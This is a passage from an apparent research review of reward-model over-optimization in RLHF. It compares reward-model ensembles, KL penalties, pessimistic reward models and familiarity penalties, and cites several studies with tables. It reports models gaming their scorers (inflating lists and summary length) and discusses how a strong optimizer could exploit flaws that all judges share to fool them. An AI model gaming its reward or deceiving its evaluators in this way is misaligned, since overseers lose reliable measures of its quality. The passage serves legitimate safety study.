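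In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then made five reward models from each language model, or 25 per task and size. Their ensembles combined reward models from either different pretraining runs or the same run.

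Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but often gave their highest scores to different answers when there were many to score. When the largest models scored 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two models from different pretraining runs gave the same summary the highest score only 26% of the time. For two models from the same pretraining run, the figure was 43%.

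They also trained a chat model with several strengths of KL penalty. The table shows how a much larger reward model rated the chat model's answers. The ensembles here combine five of the smallest reward models, each from a different pretraining run.

| KL penalty | One reward model | Average of five | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
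| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

A single reward model did best with a penalty of 0.1, and the ensemble did best with 0.05. Halving the penalty again reduced quality for both, but much less for the ensemble. At 0.3, the choice of scorer hardly mattered, probably because training barely changed the chat model. So the ensemble made a weaker penalty worthwhile, but some penalty was still necessary.

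With the largest reward models, the ensemble was still improving at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01. This result may be too optimistic, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking. Using a general language model that wasn't trained on that data as the judge revealed more cases where quality fell as the chat model moved further away.

The right-hand column shows the most cautious rule in the table, which never beat the plain average. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs raised this to 90.0%, while choosing by their lowest score raised it only to 88.3%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging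 out individual models' mistakes rather than from requiring the models to agree. Coste and colleagues found a clearer advantage for caution, but mainly with noisy labels.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a theoretical account of when caution matters. They imagine an adversary who can make the possible scores worse, but pays a KL cost for departing from what the reward models believe. The resulting cautious score is

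$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the reward models. When β is very large, the formula gives the plain average, and when β approaches zero it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

In the burrito table, the toxic burrito scores 7.2 and the ordinary one 6.8 when β is 10. When β is 1, the toxic one scores only 3.6 and the ordinary one 6.7. Hahami and colleagues also use β for the strength of the KL penalty on the language model, so the score becomes more cautious as that penalty weakens. They use one value for simplicity and acknowledge that the two could differ. They ran no experiments, but their formula gives designers a reason to add caution when they weaken the KL penalty.

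### Errors that the scorers share

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in an ensemble partly help one another and partly herd, meaning that they share the same errors. During training, the share of the chat model's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. In a third task, where the score rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All of these changes occurred in training with an ensemble, because its members all gave such answers high scores.

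Their explanation is that an ensemble can estimate its uncertainty well near its training data but be overconfident far from it. Search moves the answers far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Agreement among models is much weaker evidence if they share even a modest flaw. Suppose each of five models overrates 10% of bad burritos. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate only one bad burrito in 100,000. If half of each model's mistakes come from a flaw that all five share, they all overrate at least one in 20.

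Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure this with a standard formula. If J judges have equally large errors, with an average correlation of ρ between them, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

In their tests on small open models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8 independent judges.

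Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the part of their error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding some amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error. The scores stay the same, so nobody can tell from them whether the original or the altered values are correct. If five models each give the lead burrito an 8, it could be excellent, or it could be poisonous and all five could be wrong, and somebody has to test it for lead to find out.

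They then compared six ways of choosing among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Five judges did slightly better than one. No rule, including taking the lowest score, differed reliably from the plain average in how often it chose a correct answer. This is weak evidence against the cautious rules, because the model answering the problems was right only 3% of the time, which left few correct answers to find.

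Afrin and Shihab also derived an upper limit on the remaining error, using two outside measures of quality whose own errors are unrelated. With 80 test problems, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of answers. Finding good outside measures is also hard. Two judges from different model families agreed moderately about mathematics (correlation 0.42), but on open-ended questions the correlation was −0.21, so each tended to rank lower what the other ranked higher.

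Language models that answer questions directly show similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many of the high-risk errors were unanimous in groups of three models answering medical questions. These models were not reward models, but developers often use language models to judge answers.

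Independent pretraining reduced the overlap in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but the five runs still drew on the same collection of web text. This gives some support for taking the concept's examples and the base distribution from different sources.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another cautious method uses one reward model and lowers the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar. This is close to accepting only burritos like the training examples. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and they use the size of its error as the penalty.

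They then chose among up to 512 answers in three ways: by the reward model's score, by familiarity alone, or by a combination of the two. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved, first with the best number of samples and then with all 512.

| Problems | Score alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
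| Harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Hard general reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The combination did best on the problems most like those used to train the second network. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and taking the most familiar answer worked better. When a score is bad enough, ignoring it may work better than adding caution to it.

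Some of the benefit came from formatting. The reward model tended to give high scores to long answers with many steps, even if they were wrong and didn't follow the required format. Familiar answers usually did follow the format. In one example, a wrong answer to a problem about laundry ranked first out of 1,000 by score, but fell to 996th with the penalty included. The improvement depends on typical answers being reasonably good. If the base model usually made the same arithmetic mistake, the penalty would favor answers containing it.

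The results also depended on how the system measured familiarity. When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's description, accuracy on school mathematics stayed below 75% at 512 samples. A more elaborate second network predicted the descriptions more accurately but led to slightly worse answers, apparently because it also became good at predicting unusual descriptions. The same difficulty arises with conservative concepts, because someone has to decide which differences from the examples matter.

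Yu and colleagues also combined their penalty with Huang and colleagues' limit on χ² divergence. On school mathematics, the combination was about as stable as the penalty alone, so the limit seems to have added little. One likely reason is that the two safeguards overlap. The second network learned what is ordinary from the base model's own answers, so the penalty already roughly measures distance from the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling also caps every density ratio at 512 in these tests, even without the χ² limit.

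*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal description in the reward model is far from those of the starting language model's answers. This penalty both limits distance from a base model and works as caution about the score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead compares answers with the reward model's training data, counting the tokens, or pieces of text, that those data don't support. Under ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as quality began to decline, while the proposed method kept it low. A designer who wants two safeguards that fail in different situations has more reason to combine a limit on distance from the base model with this second kind of caution than with the first.

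### Caution in place of a distance limit

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, challenge the idea that designers need both cautious scoring and a base distribution. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to choose the best of several answers from a base model. They then adjust it to score the chosen answers lower relative to reference answers, while still requiring it to fit people's recorded preferences.

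This method is perhaps the closest of these to a conservative concept. The reward model has to fit its training examples and otherwise give the lowest scores it can, at least to the answers a search is likely to find. But the method doesn't particularly favor simplicity, and the designers have to choose how much weight to give the recorded preferences, much as they would have to choose the penalty for a concept's width.

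On the Reddit summaries, choosing answers with the adjusted reward model raised their win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained a language model on the adjusted scores with no KL penalty. The model moved far from its starting distribution and still performed well. They argue that a KL penalty excludes good models merely for being different from the starting model, and that a sufficiently pessimistic reward model makes the penalty unnecessary.

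This is good evidence that some systems can do without a KL penalty, but the method still uses the base distribution to supply the answers for finding the reward model's mistakes. The theorem covers only choosing the best of several samples, and it guarantees good results only compared with policies whose answers the preference data cover. A model trained without a limit may produce answers those data don't cover. Summarizing Reddit posts also gives an optimizer fewer opportunities for serious harm than cooking does.

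*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines language models that first learn from a fixed set of preferences and then continue training on live scores. Keeping a model closer to its reference in the first stage can lead it to exploit the score more in the second, although developers usually assume that staying closer is safer. Designers therefore can't judge a limit only by how well it works in the stage where it applies.

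Developers rely mostly on the distance limit. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the KL penalty is still the most popular way to keep a model from over-optimizing its score as of 2026, and many alternatives disappear by the next generation of models. Ensembles are expensive, and Yu and colleagues note that organizations typically train only one reward model for each kind of task.

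### Hidden causes and stronger optimizers

In all the language-model experiments, the reward model scores text and can read the whole answer. Five models that judged burritos by camera, however, could agree perfectly on a poisoned one because they lacked the information to detect the poison. The experiments therefore don't test whether a system can define its concept in terms of the causes of its observations, and the language models in them had no way to tamper with a camera.

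The searches were also fairly weak. Choosing one answer out of 12,500 is about 13.6 bits of selection, and one out of 512 is 9 bits. Training can move a model much further, but the models that Coste and colleagues trained had only 1.4 billion parameters. These models could learn by trial and error that a certain style earned high scores, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that understands how its judges classify things and designs an object to convince them.

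Requiring the five models to agree may not stop such an AI. The lowest of five scores is a single number, so a strong optimizer can try to raise it directly, much as Nguyen and colleagues raised the confidence of one network. To succeed, it would need to find a flaw that all five models share, and even weak optimizers find some of these, as the lists and overlong summaries show.
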